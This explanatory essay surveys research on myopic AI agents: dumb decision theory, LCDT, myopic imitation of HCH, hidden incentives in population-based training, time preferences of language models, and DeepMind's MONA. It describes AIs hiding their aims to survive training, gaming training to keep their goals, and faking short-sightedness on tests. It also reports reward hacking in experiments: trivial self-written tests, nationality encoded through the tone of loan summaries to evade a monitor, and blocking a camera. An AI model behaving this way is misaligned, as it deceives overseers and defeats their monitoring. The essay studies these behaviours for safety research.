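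If refraining stands for deception, the reward for it in a real system might be survival. Training could heavily correct an AI that reveals its aims, so an AI benefits if its predecessors all hid theirs. Xu and Hubinger also mention deployment as a possible reward, unlikely but extremely valuable to the agent.

### Dumb decision theory

Xu and Hubinger blame most of these problems on the agent being "too smart". They suggest looking for a "dumb decision theory" (DDT), and list five things that an agent using it should do:

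1. Always defect against copies of itself in a prisoner's dilemma like the game above. It should also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has filled a closed box only if it expected the agent to leave an open one behind.
2. Always try to cheat on acausal trades, which are deals between agents that cannot communicate and rely on predicting each other. It should be unable to commit itself in advance to keeping such a deal.
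3. Never reason about which of several possible situations it is in. It should always think it knows who it is.
4. Never accept a counterfactual mugging, in which an agent pays a cost because being the kind of agent that pays would have benefited it in other circumstances.
5. Never turn itself into an agent that does not use DDT, and never create one.

The fourth requirement concerns successors. In Xu and Hubinger's example, an agent can press STOP, which gives it a reward of 1 and ends the run, or DEFERENCE, which gives it a reward of −1 and the previous agent a reward of 10. The previous agent would therefore prefer a successor that presses DEFERENCE. An agent facing these buttons might do so in case it is a simulation that its predecessor is using to decide whether to let it exist. A deployed AI that reasoned this way could end up serving the aims of its earlier versions.

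A commenter on the proposal objected that the third requirement is too weak, because an agent can be quite sure who it is and also sure that it is in a simulation. Developers would have to give the agent a specific belief about where it came from, and the commenter doubted that anyone can shape an AI's beliefs so precisely. Acting only on the most probable world model, as BoMAI does, helps an agent that thinks it might be in a simulation, but not one that thinks it probably is.

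### Why causal decision theory fails the fifth requirement

Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an action only by what it causes. Xu and Hubinger think CDT meets the first, second and fourth requirements and perhaps the third. It fails the fifth because CDT agents do worse than some other agents in many problems, and a CDT agent can foresee this. CDT treats self-modification like any other action, so it recommends that the agent rewrite itself if the effects are good enough.

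Suppose an agent can write a program to choose between the boxes on its behalf, and a predictor reads the program before it chooses. The open box contains 1, and the closed box contains 10 if the predictor expects the program to take only that box. A CDT agent that has to choose for itself, after the prediction, takes both boxes and gets 1, because the predictor expected this and left the closed box empty. If it can write the program first, which reduces its reward by 2, it writes one that takes only the closed box and ends up with 8. A CDT agent chooses to do this because writing the program causes the predictor to fill the box. All of this happens within one episode, so γ = 0 does not prevent it.

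The program still exists after the episode ends. If it keeps bargains with anyone who can predict it, and later faces the button, it may choose not to press it, even though its maker would have. The maker gives no weight to that, just as the warehouse agent gave almost none to the late failure of its tool.

Xu and Hubinger state without qualification that CDT agents will modify themselves in this way, which is too strong for an agent with γ = 0. The button problem alone gives such an agent no reason to rewrite itself, because a rewrite cannot change what its predecessor did and the agent gives no weight to benefits in later episodes. To have a reason, it needs a reward in the same episode that depends on the rewrite. Another AI that can read its code could provide one. An agent with a higher γ would have many more opportunities to gain by rewriting itself.

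Another commenter thought ordinary reinforcement learning might produce much of the desired behaviour, because it rewards agents for defecting and for refusing to pay counterfactual muggers if training includes such situations. But they thought the fifth requirement would be hard to guarantee, because they expected long-term values to prevail once an agent reasons at length.

### A myopic imitator that does long-term work

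Carlsmith describes a demand for far-sighted systems, so even a perfect DDT agent would be of little use if it could do only short-term work. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2021) argues that a myopic agent could do long-term work by imitating a far-sighted process. "Prosaic" here means using current machine learning methods.

The agent would care only about making its next action as close as possible to what some safe process would do. Hubinger's usual example of such a process is HCH, an imaginary arrangement in which a human answers questions with help from simulated copies of the same human, who can consult further copies. HCH would take far too much computation to run directly, so the agent would use its own methods to work out what HCH would produce.

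Suppose HCH would design a warehouse program that stays reliable for ten years. To match that design, the imitator must work out what could go wrong in the tenth year. But its only objective is to match HCH's design, not to bring about any of the consequences it predicts, so it has no reason to alter the design to cause something else later.

Hubinger does not expect training on imitation alone to produce an agent like this. Under his plan, developers would start with a model too simple to deceive anyone, check that it belongs to the myopic class, and keep it in that class throughout training. They would test its behaviour and correct any problems only after that. He expects checking that the model is myopic to be the hardest part.

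He also admits that the imitator must not cooperate with similar agents across time, turn itself into a different sort of agent, or "spin up other agents that act non-myopically". He calls these problems "really not that hard to solve" and claims that an existing proposal, LCDT, "definitely solves all of these problems".

### How LCDT works

Adam Shimi and Hubinger set out the proposal in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021). An LCDT ("Lonely CDT") agent starts with a causal model of the world that labels which parts are agents making decisions. Before choosing, it cuts the last link in every causal path from its current decision to another agent's decision or to one of its own later decisions. It then applies CDT to what remains.

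For a single other agent, the difference comes down to one term. Let a be the agent's action, h the other agent's decision and U the utility of the two together. CDT chooses a to maximise

$$\sum_h P(h \mid a)\, U(a,h),$$

while LCDT maximises

$$\sum_h \bar P(h)\, U(a,h), \qquad \bar P(h) = \sum_{a'} \pi(a')\, P(h \mid a').$$

Here π is a fixed set of probabilities for what the LCDT agent will do. The other agent's decision still matters, but the LCDT agent plans as if it could not change that decision. The cuts apply only while the LCDT agent is choosing, so it can still learn how people really respond to it.

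One of Shimi and Hubinger's test problems rewards deception directly. In a version with illustrative payoffs, an agent plays ten rounds, choosing between two actions in each. In the first nine, it knows what a human will do and earns 1 each time it matches the human's action. In the tenth, a match earns 100. The human picks at random in that round unless the agent failed to match in all nine earlier rounds, in which case the human copies the agent.

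A CDT agent fails on purpose in the first nine rounds because doing so earns 100 points, while matching throughout earns 9 + 50 = 59. An LCDT agent assumes that its early actions don't affect the human's last decision. It therefore expects 50 points from the tenth round whatever it does earlier, so it matches in the first nine rounds to earn the other nine points.

The same cut removes a motive for building sub-agents. Suppose the agent can do a job itself and earn 5, or spend 2 on building a helper that will earn 20 for it. A CDT agent builds the helper, for a net gain of 18. If π assigns building a 10% probability, an LCDT agent expects 2 from the helper's work whichever option it takes. It values doing the job at 7 and building the helper at 0, so it does the job. Hubinger's claim that an LCDT agent does not build a far-sighted helper for the sake of its help holds up on this point.

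Shimi and Hubinger test self-modification with an imitator that can alter its own internal model of HCH. A CDT agent changes the model so that it always gives the same answer, which is easy to match. An LCDT agent thinks the change would have no effect, and they assume that it then does whatever takes the least effort, which is nothing. If LCDT is weakened even slightly, so that the agent can take account of its influence through one other decision, the agent alters the model again.

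LCDT has serious drawbacks. The agent sees no point in asking a person to open a door, because it thinks the request cannot affect what the person does. LCDT also depends on which parts of the agent's model are labelled as agents. If the model represents a person as a collection of biological mechanisms, none of them labelled as an agent, LCDT does not stop the agent from manipulating that person.

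LCDT also does not impose a short horizon. The agent may begin a long project, such as a paperclip factory, if no other agent stands between its actions and the result and it expects its later selves to carry on. A commenter also pointed out that an LCDT agent can still be uncertain about where it is. Someone could run a thousand simulated copies of it and have a simple program reward a particular action. The program is not an agent, so LCDT would not cut the link between the action and the reward.

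### What LCDT does to the agent's picture of the world

Joe Collman, another alignment researcher, argued in the comments that an LCDT agent cannot reason sensibly about actions that change what others can do. Suppose the agent is deciding whether to burn a man's kite, and its fixed prior gives burning a 10% chance. Even after burning the kite, it must believe there is a 90% chance that the man has a kite to steer. Holtman, whose own planners use deliberately inaccurate models, pictured the man making steering movements with a rope attached to nothing.

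Hubinger accepted this consequence, since the confusion arises only while the agent is choosing and would not stop it from imitating HCH. Collman replied that such an agent might delete itself to free up disk space, because it would expect its future self to produce the same output anyway. Hubinger answered that it would also do so in training, where developers could see the problem and correct it. He wants LCDT to ensure that an agent misbehaves in deployment only if it also misbehaves in training, and does not need it to make the agent behave well.

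This defence relies on developers noticing the misbehaviour. Collman gave the example of an agent that rewires two buttons a person is choosing between. LCDT allows this because the agent changes what the buttons do, not which one the person presses. The agent would not try to hide the rewiring, but it would have no reason to reveal it either. If developers corrected every case they noticed, the agent would still misbehave in the ways they had missed.

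Collman's most serious objection concerns the imitation of HCH, which LCDT is supposed to make safe. An efficient simulation of HCH would probably contain parts that count as agents. When the LCDT agent considers adjusting the simulation, it ignores every effect that passes through those parts, so it will often be wrong about what the adjustment does. Hubinger agreed that this was "a real concern". He hoped the agent could simulate HCH without running any agents internally, which might even be safer, but conceded that this might be impossible to do efficiently. Collman doubted that the idea makes sense, since a simulation that behaves exactly like an agent seems to be one. Developers could describe the simulation as a set of parts that are not agents, but they could describe a human that way too.

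Collman also noticed that LCDT's indifference gives the agent no reason to avoid creating agents by accident. In a variation of the helper example, suppose an LCDT agent can gain 0.01 by taking an action that, as a side effect, creates an agent that will do 1,000 units of damage. If the fixed prior gives that action a 10% chance, the LCDT agent expects 100 units of damage whether or not it takes the action, so it takes it to gain the 0.01. A CDT agent that cared about the damage would refuse. LCDT therefore removes one motive for creating non-myopic agents but also the motive to prevent them, so it falls well short of the fifth requirement.

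Hubinger's defence is also weaker here than for the agent that deletes itself. Developers might watch the LCDT agent create a successor in training and see nothing wrong if the successor behaved well until the test was over.

### Where the far-sighted reasoning happens

In the comments on Hubinger's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the idea of a myopic imitator. He imagined asking an AI to design a tiny machine whose effects unfold over hours and days. He argued that this work requires planning for those later effects, whatever the AI's internal parts are optimized for. Another commenter, TekhneMakre, read this as a kind of conservation law: if a plan reliably achieves chosen effects far in the future, some reasoning about those effects must have gone into it. Yudkowsky endorsed that reading.

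Hubinger agreed with the law but denied that it counts against him. His imitator has to reason about distant effects to design the ten-year warehouse program. It is still myopic because it neither gains nor loses from those effects, and so has no reason to deceive anyone about them. This answers the objection as stated, because a system can predict the results of a plan without pursuing them.

However, this answer moves the danger to the process that the system imitates. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, expected Yudkowsky to say that HCH would then be either dangerous itself or not capable enough, and that finding a good replacement would be about as hard as the original problem. The commenter dxu, arguing from Yudkowsky's position, said that a close imitation of a process that would deceive people will deceive them too, and that a looser imitation will probably lack the planning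 ability that made the process useful. Xu and Hubinger had made a related point about the button, that every sequence of actions fits some myopic goal. For example, an agent whose only goal is to copy someone who never presses the button will never press it.

Hubinger replied that developers should not imitate anything that would deceive them. He does not think HCH would, but he concedes that it is probably not capable enough for the most important tasks. He suggests stronger objectives, such as choosing the hypothesis that best combines plausibility, as judged by HCH, with fit to the evidence. He believes a myopic agent could pursue this safely, but the essay gives no detailed argument for that.

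Yudkowsky also expected any copy of a trusted person to be imperfect, with fatal results once developers used it for vast amounts of work. Hubinger accepted this for a model that merely behaves like the person during training. He was proposing a model that aims to imitate, which would keep trying to get the imitation right in new situations. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, asked why training would produce that aim. He argued that the model already has to plan for the long term to imitate HCH, so it might simply acquire HCH's long-term goals. Hubinger said the checks during training were there to prevent this, and that people already know how to build myopic optimisers if the optimisers don't have to be competitive. Ngo asked which ones he meant, and the exchange ended there.

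Hubinger has shown that far-sighted work does not logically require a far-sighted goal. His critics have not refuted this, but they have shown that someone must still find a process that is both safe and capable, and then train a model whose only goal is to imitate it. LCDT does not help with either task, and its trouble with simulated agents may prevent an LCDT agent from imitating HCH at all.

Faithful imitation would not satisfy the fifth requirement either. Faced with a large job, a human expert might write a program that plans far ahead to do it. A perfect imitator of that expert would write the same program, even if the imitator had no long-term goals of its own and gave no weight to what the program did next. Developers could try to imitate only people who would never build such a program, but many of the people they would most like to imitate build AI systems professionally.

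## Short-horizon training that produced longer-horizon behaviour

Hubinger's imitator and the LCDT agent both depend on developers being able to produce an agent that ignores later steps. Developers can set γ = 0 with one line of code, but the trained system may still give up immediate reward for later reward. The first experiment to show this used learners that each had only one adjustable number.

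### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own past

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied systems that can make their task easier by changing the world that supplies their data. For example, a news recommender scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by learning to predict better or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. Driving readers away helps only with later predictions, so a recommender that optimises only for the present click has no incentive to do it. Myopic training therefore looks like a simple safeguard, and the paper tested experimentally whether it works.

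An agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its present action and its previous one.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more immediately but lowers the next step's reward by 1. Steady cooperation earns 0 per step, while steady defection earns −1/2. As in the button problem, an agent with γ = 0 should always defect.

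Each learner had a single parameter that set its probability of defecting, and a standard reinforcement learning method with γ = 0 adjusted that parameter. Learners trained this way almost always came to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that selected among the learners as they trained. They used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the game. After every T steps, the program ranked the learners by their latest reward, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changed the learning rates. The populations had 10, 100 or 1,000 learners. When the population was large and T was small, the learners often cooperated more than they defected, although γ was still 0.

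A prediction task gave a similar result. The learner had to guess two random numbers that average zero, so guessing 0 for each minimised the expected error at that step. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error at that step, but made the other number perfectly predictable at the next. Many learners trained with the outer loop made the high guess, while those trained without it did not.

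### How the outer loop rewards foresight

The inner loop pushes every learner towards defection, because defecting earns more at every step. The outer loop compares learners that have been acting for a while. After ten steps, a steady cooperator's latest reward is 0 and a steady defector's is −1/2, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. The result depends on which loop acts faster. A short interval between comparisons gives the outer loop more chances to copy cooperators before the inner loop pushes them towards defection, and a large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner.

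To check this explanation, Krueger and colleagues tried a different outer loop, which maximised the total reward over T steps. Compared with defecting throughout, cooperating for T steps costs T/2 and brings back T − 1, because the benefit of the last step arrives too late to count. The net gain is

$$\frac{T}{2} - 1,$$

which is 4 for T = 10 and −1/2 for T = 1. As this would suggest, the learners cooperated only when T was above 1.

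Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even at T = 1, when it ranked learners on a single step's reward. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation: a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago, which raises its present reward. In their example, five learners all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defection and earns 1/2, so the program replaces another learner with a copy of it. At the next step the copy earns 1/2, but the original earns −1/2 because of its earlier defection. If we continue the example by the same rules, both defectors soon earn −1/2 while the cooperators still earn 0, so the program replaces the defectors until all five learners cooperate again.

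A superrational agent does not press the button because its own choice is evidence about its predecessor's. Here the same correlation leads the learners to cooperate without any reasoning, because the effects of each learner's past actions count toward the ranking of its present policy.

Correlation can also have this effect without an outer loop. Q-learning with γ = 0 keeps an average of the reward that has followed each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. Suppose such an agent has been cooperating and starts to defect. Its first defection earns 1/2, but each later one earns −1/2, so the average for defection falls until it is below the average for cooperation. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time, and some much longer runs showed the same behaviour. But this happened only when Krueger and colleagues started the agent just after a cooperative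 step and gave it one invented memory of a defection that went badly. Otherwise, it always learned to defect.

This is weak evidence that ordinary training produces foresight, but it shows that an outer loop is not strictly necessary. *Non-myopia stories*, an online post that collects reasons an AI might become far-sighted, includes a note about the Q-learning result. Its author had commented that they knew of nobody who had shown such behaviour without an outer loop, and added the note after a reader pointed to these runs.

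### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through copies of the environment so that each one moves on before it can benefit from its own cooperation. The next learner to arrive gets the benefit instead, so cooperators lose their advantage in the ranking. BoMAI's sealed room similarly prevents the agent from benefiting from anything it sets up outside.

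Swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level of learners trained without an outer loop, and in the Q-learning runs it eliminated behaviour that was mostly cooperative. The main exception was a population of 10 with T = 1, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

A more realistic simulation modelled a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw visited less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. This extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, so tests of weaker ones would have missed it. Swapping did little to slow the change, probably because the copies of the site had become different enough to need different recommendations.

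*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that shortening the horizon removes the incentive for influence that takes longer than the horizon to carry out, but leaves some incentives for faster influence.

The learners in these experiments only changed their environment, but an outer loop could also select for building tools. *Non-myopia stories* describes 100 hypothetical stamp-collecting AIs that earn reward for each day's stamps. Every 50 days, an outer loop copies the best 50 over the worst 50. Suppose a collector can give up 10 stamps on the first day to build a machine that adds one stamp on every later day. The machine lowers that day's reward but adds a net 39 stamps over the 50 days. If another machine takes only 8 stamps to build and works equally well until day 50, but then destroys the collection, the net gain by day 50 is 41. A ranking by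 total stamps would therefore favour the collector with the destructive machine. The damage would lower that collector's total in the next ranking, but by then the outer loop would have copied it. The outer loop has lengthened the horizon from one day to 50, and the warehouse agent's problem recurs at the new horizon.

Developers also act as an outer loop when they train several versions of a system and keep the one that does best. *Non-myopia stories* considers this a fairly weak form of selection and leaves open whether it is strong enough to produce foresight. Keeping the best of 1,000 versions provides only about 10 bits of selection, far less than repeated copying across a large population provides. However, developers may judge a version by months of results, much longer than the intervals in these experiments.

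### Whether gradient descent removes concern for later episodes

Most training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a model's parameters to improve its score on the current episode, rather than replacing some learners with copies of others. In the comments on Wei Dai's 2019 post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, researchers disagreed about how this affects a model's concern for later episodes.

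Dai argued that gradient descent should remove that concern. If a model sacrifices some of its current score to improve a later one, the gradient points away from the parameters responsible. Dai thought some parameters probably control how far ahead a model plans, so training would keep adjusting them until the model optimised only for the current episode. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano added that most commonly used algorithms are known to maximise reward within each episode, at least roughly.

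Some algorithms that evaluate one episode at a time lack this property. Another commenter described one that scrambles a model's parameters whenever the model fails at an episode's goal and otherwise leaves them unchanged. After a long time, the surviving model is likely to be one whose actions also help it succeed in later episodes. Christiano replied that such an algorithm optimises total performance and so is not really episodic, but he knew of no mechanical test for telling whether an algorithm is episodic. The commenter agreed that gradient descent does not work this way.

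Hubinger replied to Dai that γ applies only between steps within an episode, not between episodes. He thought an agent whose actions can affect the next episode would naturally generalise by continuing to discount past the boundary. With γ = 0.99, an agent ten steps from the end of an episode would then give the first step of the next one a weight of about 0.90, although training gave it no weight. Dai asked why developers should not also set the discount factor within the episode to zero. He had mainly been thinking of systems that answer a single question, which may not have learned any discounting to extend.

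The two positions are compatible, because the effect of gradient descent on a model's concern for the future depends on whether that concern lowers reward during training. In the prisoner's dilemma, concern for the next step lowers reward by 1/2 every time, and learners without an outer loop lost it, as Dai would expect. But suppose developers reset the environment after every episode, and the model knows this. A model that cares about later episodes cannot affect them, so it acts exactly like one that does not and gets the same reward. Resets therefore prevent the model from acting on this concern during training, but they also remove the penalty that might have led gradient descent to eliminate it.

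In that case, something else determines which goal the model learns. *Non-myopia stories* suggests that training may favour simpler goals, and "collect stamps" is simpler than "collect stamps until 11:59 pm today".

Caring about later episodes might even raise the score in the current one. In another example from the same post, a collector wants only blue stamps, so it ignores other colours and scores poorly. If it came to care about the distant future, it might collect every colour during training so that gradient descent would not change its goal. This would raise its score, so training would reinforce its concern for the distant future. The argument assumes that the collector understands its own training, and that gradient descent can more easily make it care about the distant future than change which stamps it wants. No experiment described here tests either assumption.

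*Scheming AIs* helps to separate these possibilities by defining an episode as a stretch of time such that training does not penalise a model for ignoring everything after it. This may differ from what engineers call an episode, such as one game of chess. When the outer loop runs in the prisoner's dilemma, a single step is not an episode in this sense, even though γ = 0, because the program overwrites learners that ignore the next step. The definition leaves open whether training penalises a model for caring about what happens after the episode, which Dai and Hubinger disagreed about.

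### Looking for foresight in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its first stage of training scores only its prediction of the next token. Fine-tuning often uses ratings of whole answers, which could teach the model to choose a less likely token now so that the rest of the answer is better.

In 2022, Evan R. Murphy and a co-author looked for this behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-3 models and their fine-tuned versions. They wrote 1,088 prompts that asked the model to choose at random between a harmless option and an abusive or false one, each labelled with a neutral letter. The original models gave the two letters nearly equal probabilities, while three of the four fine-tuned models clearly favoured the letter of the harmless option. The fine-tuned models showed little preference on 1,122 control prompts, in which both options were abusive or both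 were harmless.

This could be foresight, since the letter is harmless and the abuse would come later, but Murphy and the co-author realised that a model could behave this way without looking ahead. The prompt already contains the abusive text, so the model may associate the letter beside it with abuse. They began a follow-up to compare prompts that need only a letter in reply with prompts that imply repeating the whole option. Stronger avoidance in the second case would suggest that the model was taking later tokens into account.

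Even that result would be ambiguous. A pure next-token predictor continuing a transcript in which an assistant is never offensive would also avoid the letter that leads to abuse, because such an assistant would be unlikely to choose it. Fine-tuning may just have taught the models to write as if they were always continuing such a transcript. Most of the fine-tuned models had also learned by imitating highly rated answers, not by reinforcement learning, so their training may have given them little incentive to do worse on one token in order to do better on another.

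Any such test has to distinguish predicting later tokens from sacrificing accuracy on the current token to do better on later ones. A model choosing between "a" and "an" does better if it can guess the coming noun. If it guesses the noun only to get the article right, it is still myopic in the sense that matters for safety. Even a real sacrifice would be little evidence that the model cares about later episodes, because fine-tuning scores the whole answer as part of a single episode.

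The prisoner's dilemma is hard to apply to a finished language model because the game tests a training method. Explaining the payoffs in a prompt tests how the model responds to that prompt, and the model may cooperate simply because people in similar texts do. Fine-tuning the model on the game with γ = 0 would be a more direct test.

### The time preferences of finished models

More recent experiments borrow a method from psychology and ask models to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) fitted a hyperbolic discount curve to the answers, with a weight of 1/(1 + kD) for a delay of D days. They found values of k below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. At these rates, a reward loses half its value after more than 200 days for models and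 about 77 days for people.

The patience these figures suggest is unstable. Step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also offered the smaller model either $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years for the money to be useful. Only the $20,000 could meet the deadline, but the model chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Of the 30 models they tested, only some of the most advanced, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

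Other studies cast doubt on the idea that a language model has a single discount rate. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the tested models' choices did not fit standard discounting, under which a larger premium for waiting should make waiting more attractive. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-Reasoner chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. *EconEvals* (2025) converts each model's choices into an annual interest rate and scores how consistently the model applies it, but it asks the model to choose on behalf of a user, so the rate may reflect the model's idea of good financial advice.

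All of these studies test finished models with questions about money, so they cannot show how the discount factor used in training affects a model's horizon. A model could recommend patience with savings and still give no weight to anything after the current conversation, or the reverse. Rios-Sialer and colleagues shifted a model's preference without retraining it by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, which made the odds of a long-term answer about 3.4 times higher. They describe this evidence as suggestive, and stronger interventions degraded the model's writing.

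### What a developer can infer from γ

The discount factor determines how much credit the inner training loop gives an action for later rewards. If γ = 0, the loop does not directly reinforce sacrificing immediate reward for later reward, and the simplest learners of Krueger and colleagues did not learn to do so. A developer can reasonably expect the same when sacrifices reduce reward during training, nothing else selects among versions of the system, and the system's past behaviour does not distort the estimated value of its present actions.

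Without those conditions, 1/(1 − γ) may badly underestimate how far ahead the system effectively looks. The developer also needs to know the longest period over which a program or a person compares versions and discards some. If a team sets γ = 0.9 but keeps whichever version has earned the most reward after 1,000 steps, it is selecting for results far beyond the ten-step effective horizon.

Such a mistake could change what the system builds. In the earlier choice between a cheap tool and a reliable one, an agent with γ = 0.9 built neither, and one with γ = 0.99 built the cheap one. Developers who chose 0.9 to be safe might therefore get a system that behaves like the agent with γ = 0.99.

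Measuring the horizon directly would be better than inferring it from the discount factor γ. Developers could have the trained system choose between a small benefit now and a larger one later, and vary the delay, sometimes past the end of the episode. Choosing to wait a long time would be evidence of a long horizon, unless habit or imitation explained it. Refusing to wait would be weaker evidence of a short horizon, because a far-sighted system that recognised the test might refuse in order to appear short-sighted.

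## Training on single steps with far-sighted approval

An agent rewarded only for the present step has no reason to learn to prepare for later ones. In January 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed that an overseer could supply the missing foresight. In their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), the overseer scores each action by how useful it is likely to be in the long run. Training reinforces the action according to this score and its immediate reward, regardless of what actually happens later. MONA resembles the myopic reinforcement learning that Leike and colleagues discussed in 2018.

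### The two objectives

Let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s. At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy π that chooses

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \Big( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big]\Big).$$

The sum runs to the end of the episode at step T, so each action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. MONA replaces the sum with a term for approval:

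$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \big( r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a) \big).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. Suppose an action gives a reward of −1 now and leads to a reward of 10 three steps later. With γ = 1, ordinary training credits the action with 9. Under MONA it gets −1 plus $r^A$, so the agent learns to take it only if the overseer's estimate is above 1.

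MONA is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. Some hacks take several steps, such as covering a sensor and then exploiting its failure. Ordinary training reinforces covering the sensor because doing so leads to reward later. Under MONA, an overseer who sees no point in covering the sensor gives that step low approval, so the agent does not learn it. The overseer doesn't have to know that a hack is possible.

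*MONA* states this as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive on something if it could get more reward by controlling that thing directly. An ordinary agent has this incentive for every later state and reward in the episode, while a MONA agent has it only for the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward, and the approval. A MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about what it is doing now, and MONA does not protect against single-step hacks.

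### The three experiments

The DeepMind researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. The first represents delegated oversight, in which developers rely on an agent to help evaluate its own work. The agent, a copy of the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, read a programming problem and wrote ten tests for a solution. A second copy scored the tests for correctness. The agent then wrote a program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, less a small penalty for length.

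The agent could cheat by writing tests that were correct but trivial. After about 500 training steps, an ordinary agent asked to sort a list wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list. Its program returned the input unchanged, while the MONA agent's program sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA agents earned less of the reward used in training but did better on tests that the researchers had kept back.

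The test score counted only a tenth as much as the program score. An ordinary agent that lowered its test score by 0.5 would therefore lose 0.05, but it would gain 0.2 if its program then passed two more tests. MONA removes this trade-off by evaluating the tests separately.

But an easy test can be just as correct as a thorough one, so it is not obvious why a MONA agent would write thorough tests. In a June 2025 interview, the podcast host Daniel Filan raised this with David Lindner, one of the DeepMind researchers. Lindner thought the model that scored the tests probably gave thorough ones higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The researchers had not tried a scorer that checked only correctness. Both methods used the same scorer, so the difference in their results still comes from the horizon, but MONA's success may have depended on an overseer with better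 judgement than its instructions required.

The second setting represents encoded reasoning. The agent first summarised an invented loan application, and a monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. The agent then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary, earning 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. By design, nationality always indicated the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

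Ordinary agents scored well above 0.4, although the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. Changing only the nationality in an application changed these agents' decisions. They conveyed nationality through the tone of their summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect their decisions.

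The monitor does not seem to have caused this concealment. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded references to nationality, and the results were almost the same. *MONA three month later*, an update on the work, suggests that earlier safety training had already made the model less likely to mention nationality, so it used the information in a less obvious way.

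The third setting, Camera Dropbox, represents sensor tampering over a longer period. An agent on a four-by-four grid earns 1 for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole, and loses 0.01 per step for up to 50 steps. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to deliver one box, but it can block the camera with one box and then deliver both. That earns nearly 2 instead of nearly 1. The designers value the second box at −1, so the hack is worth about 0 to them.

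Here the approval came from each state's long-term value to an agent that behaved as intended. With a one-step horizon, the agent delivered one box, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but even with large errors it performed well without hacking at some horizons.

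The researchers also trained small neural networks on this task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in their published data, ordinary training produced hacking in 91.5% of cases and intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA produced hacking in 0% and intended behaviour in 99.9%. In another run, they started MONA from a network that always hacked, and it learned to stop, so MONA does more than keep the agent from discovering the hack.

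The researchers built these settings to produce hacking. In early versions of the programming task, the model rarely tried to hack, and both methods produced safe behaviour. The researchers then told the model to act as a bad programmer, which gave training something to improve. In another setting, two agents bid against each other in auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude, but it did not, so there was no collusion for MONA to prevent.

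### What the overseer may look at

Training on single steps is not enough if the approval depends on results. The researchers showed this in the loan task by giving each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which made the decision. They used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the tone influenced the frozen copy's decision.

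*MONA* therefore recommends basing approval on what the overseer can foresee, without observing what the action leads to. In the safest version, the overseer approves an action only if it would help them complete the task themselves. A less restrictive version lets them approve an action if they can see why it would be useful to the agent. At the other extreme, the overseer waits for the episode to finish and calculates approval from the rewards, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

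Consulting a better forecaster can be risky too. If the overseer used a prediction market to forecast how well a loan summary would score, some traders might notice the hidden clue to nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score well. *MONA three month later* therefore rules out highly accurate simulators and prediction markets as sources of approval.

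Human judgement is expensive, so developers would probably train a model to imitate it. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox. One model predicted the probability of intended behaviour, another predicted the probability of hacking, and the difference between the two probabilities served as the approval. With the best overseer of this kind, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases and failed at the task in the rest.

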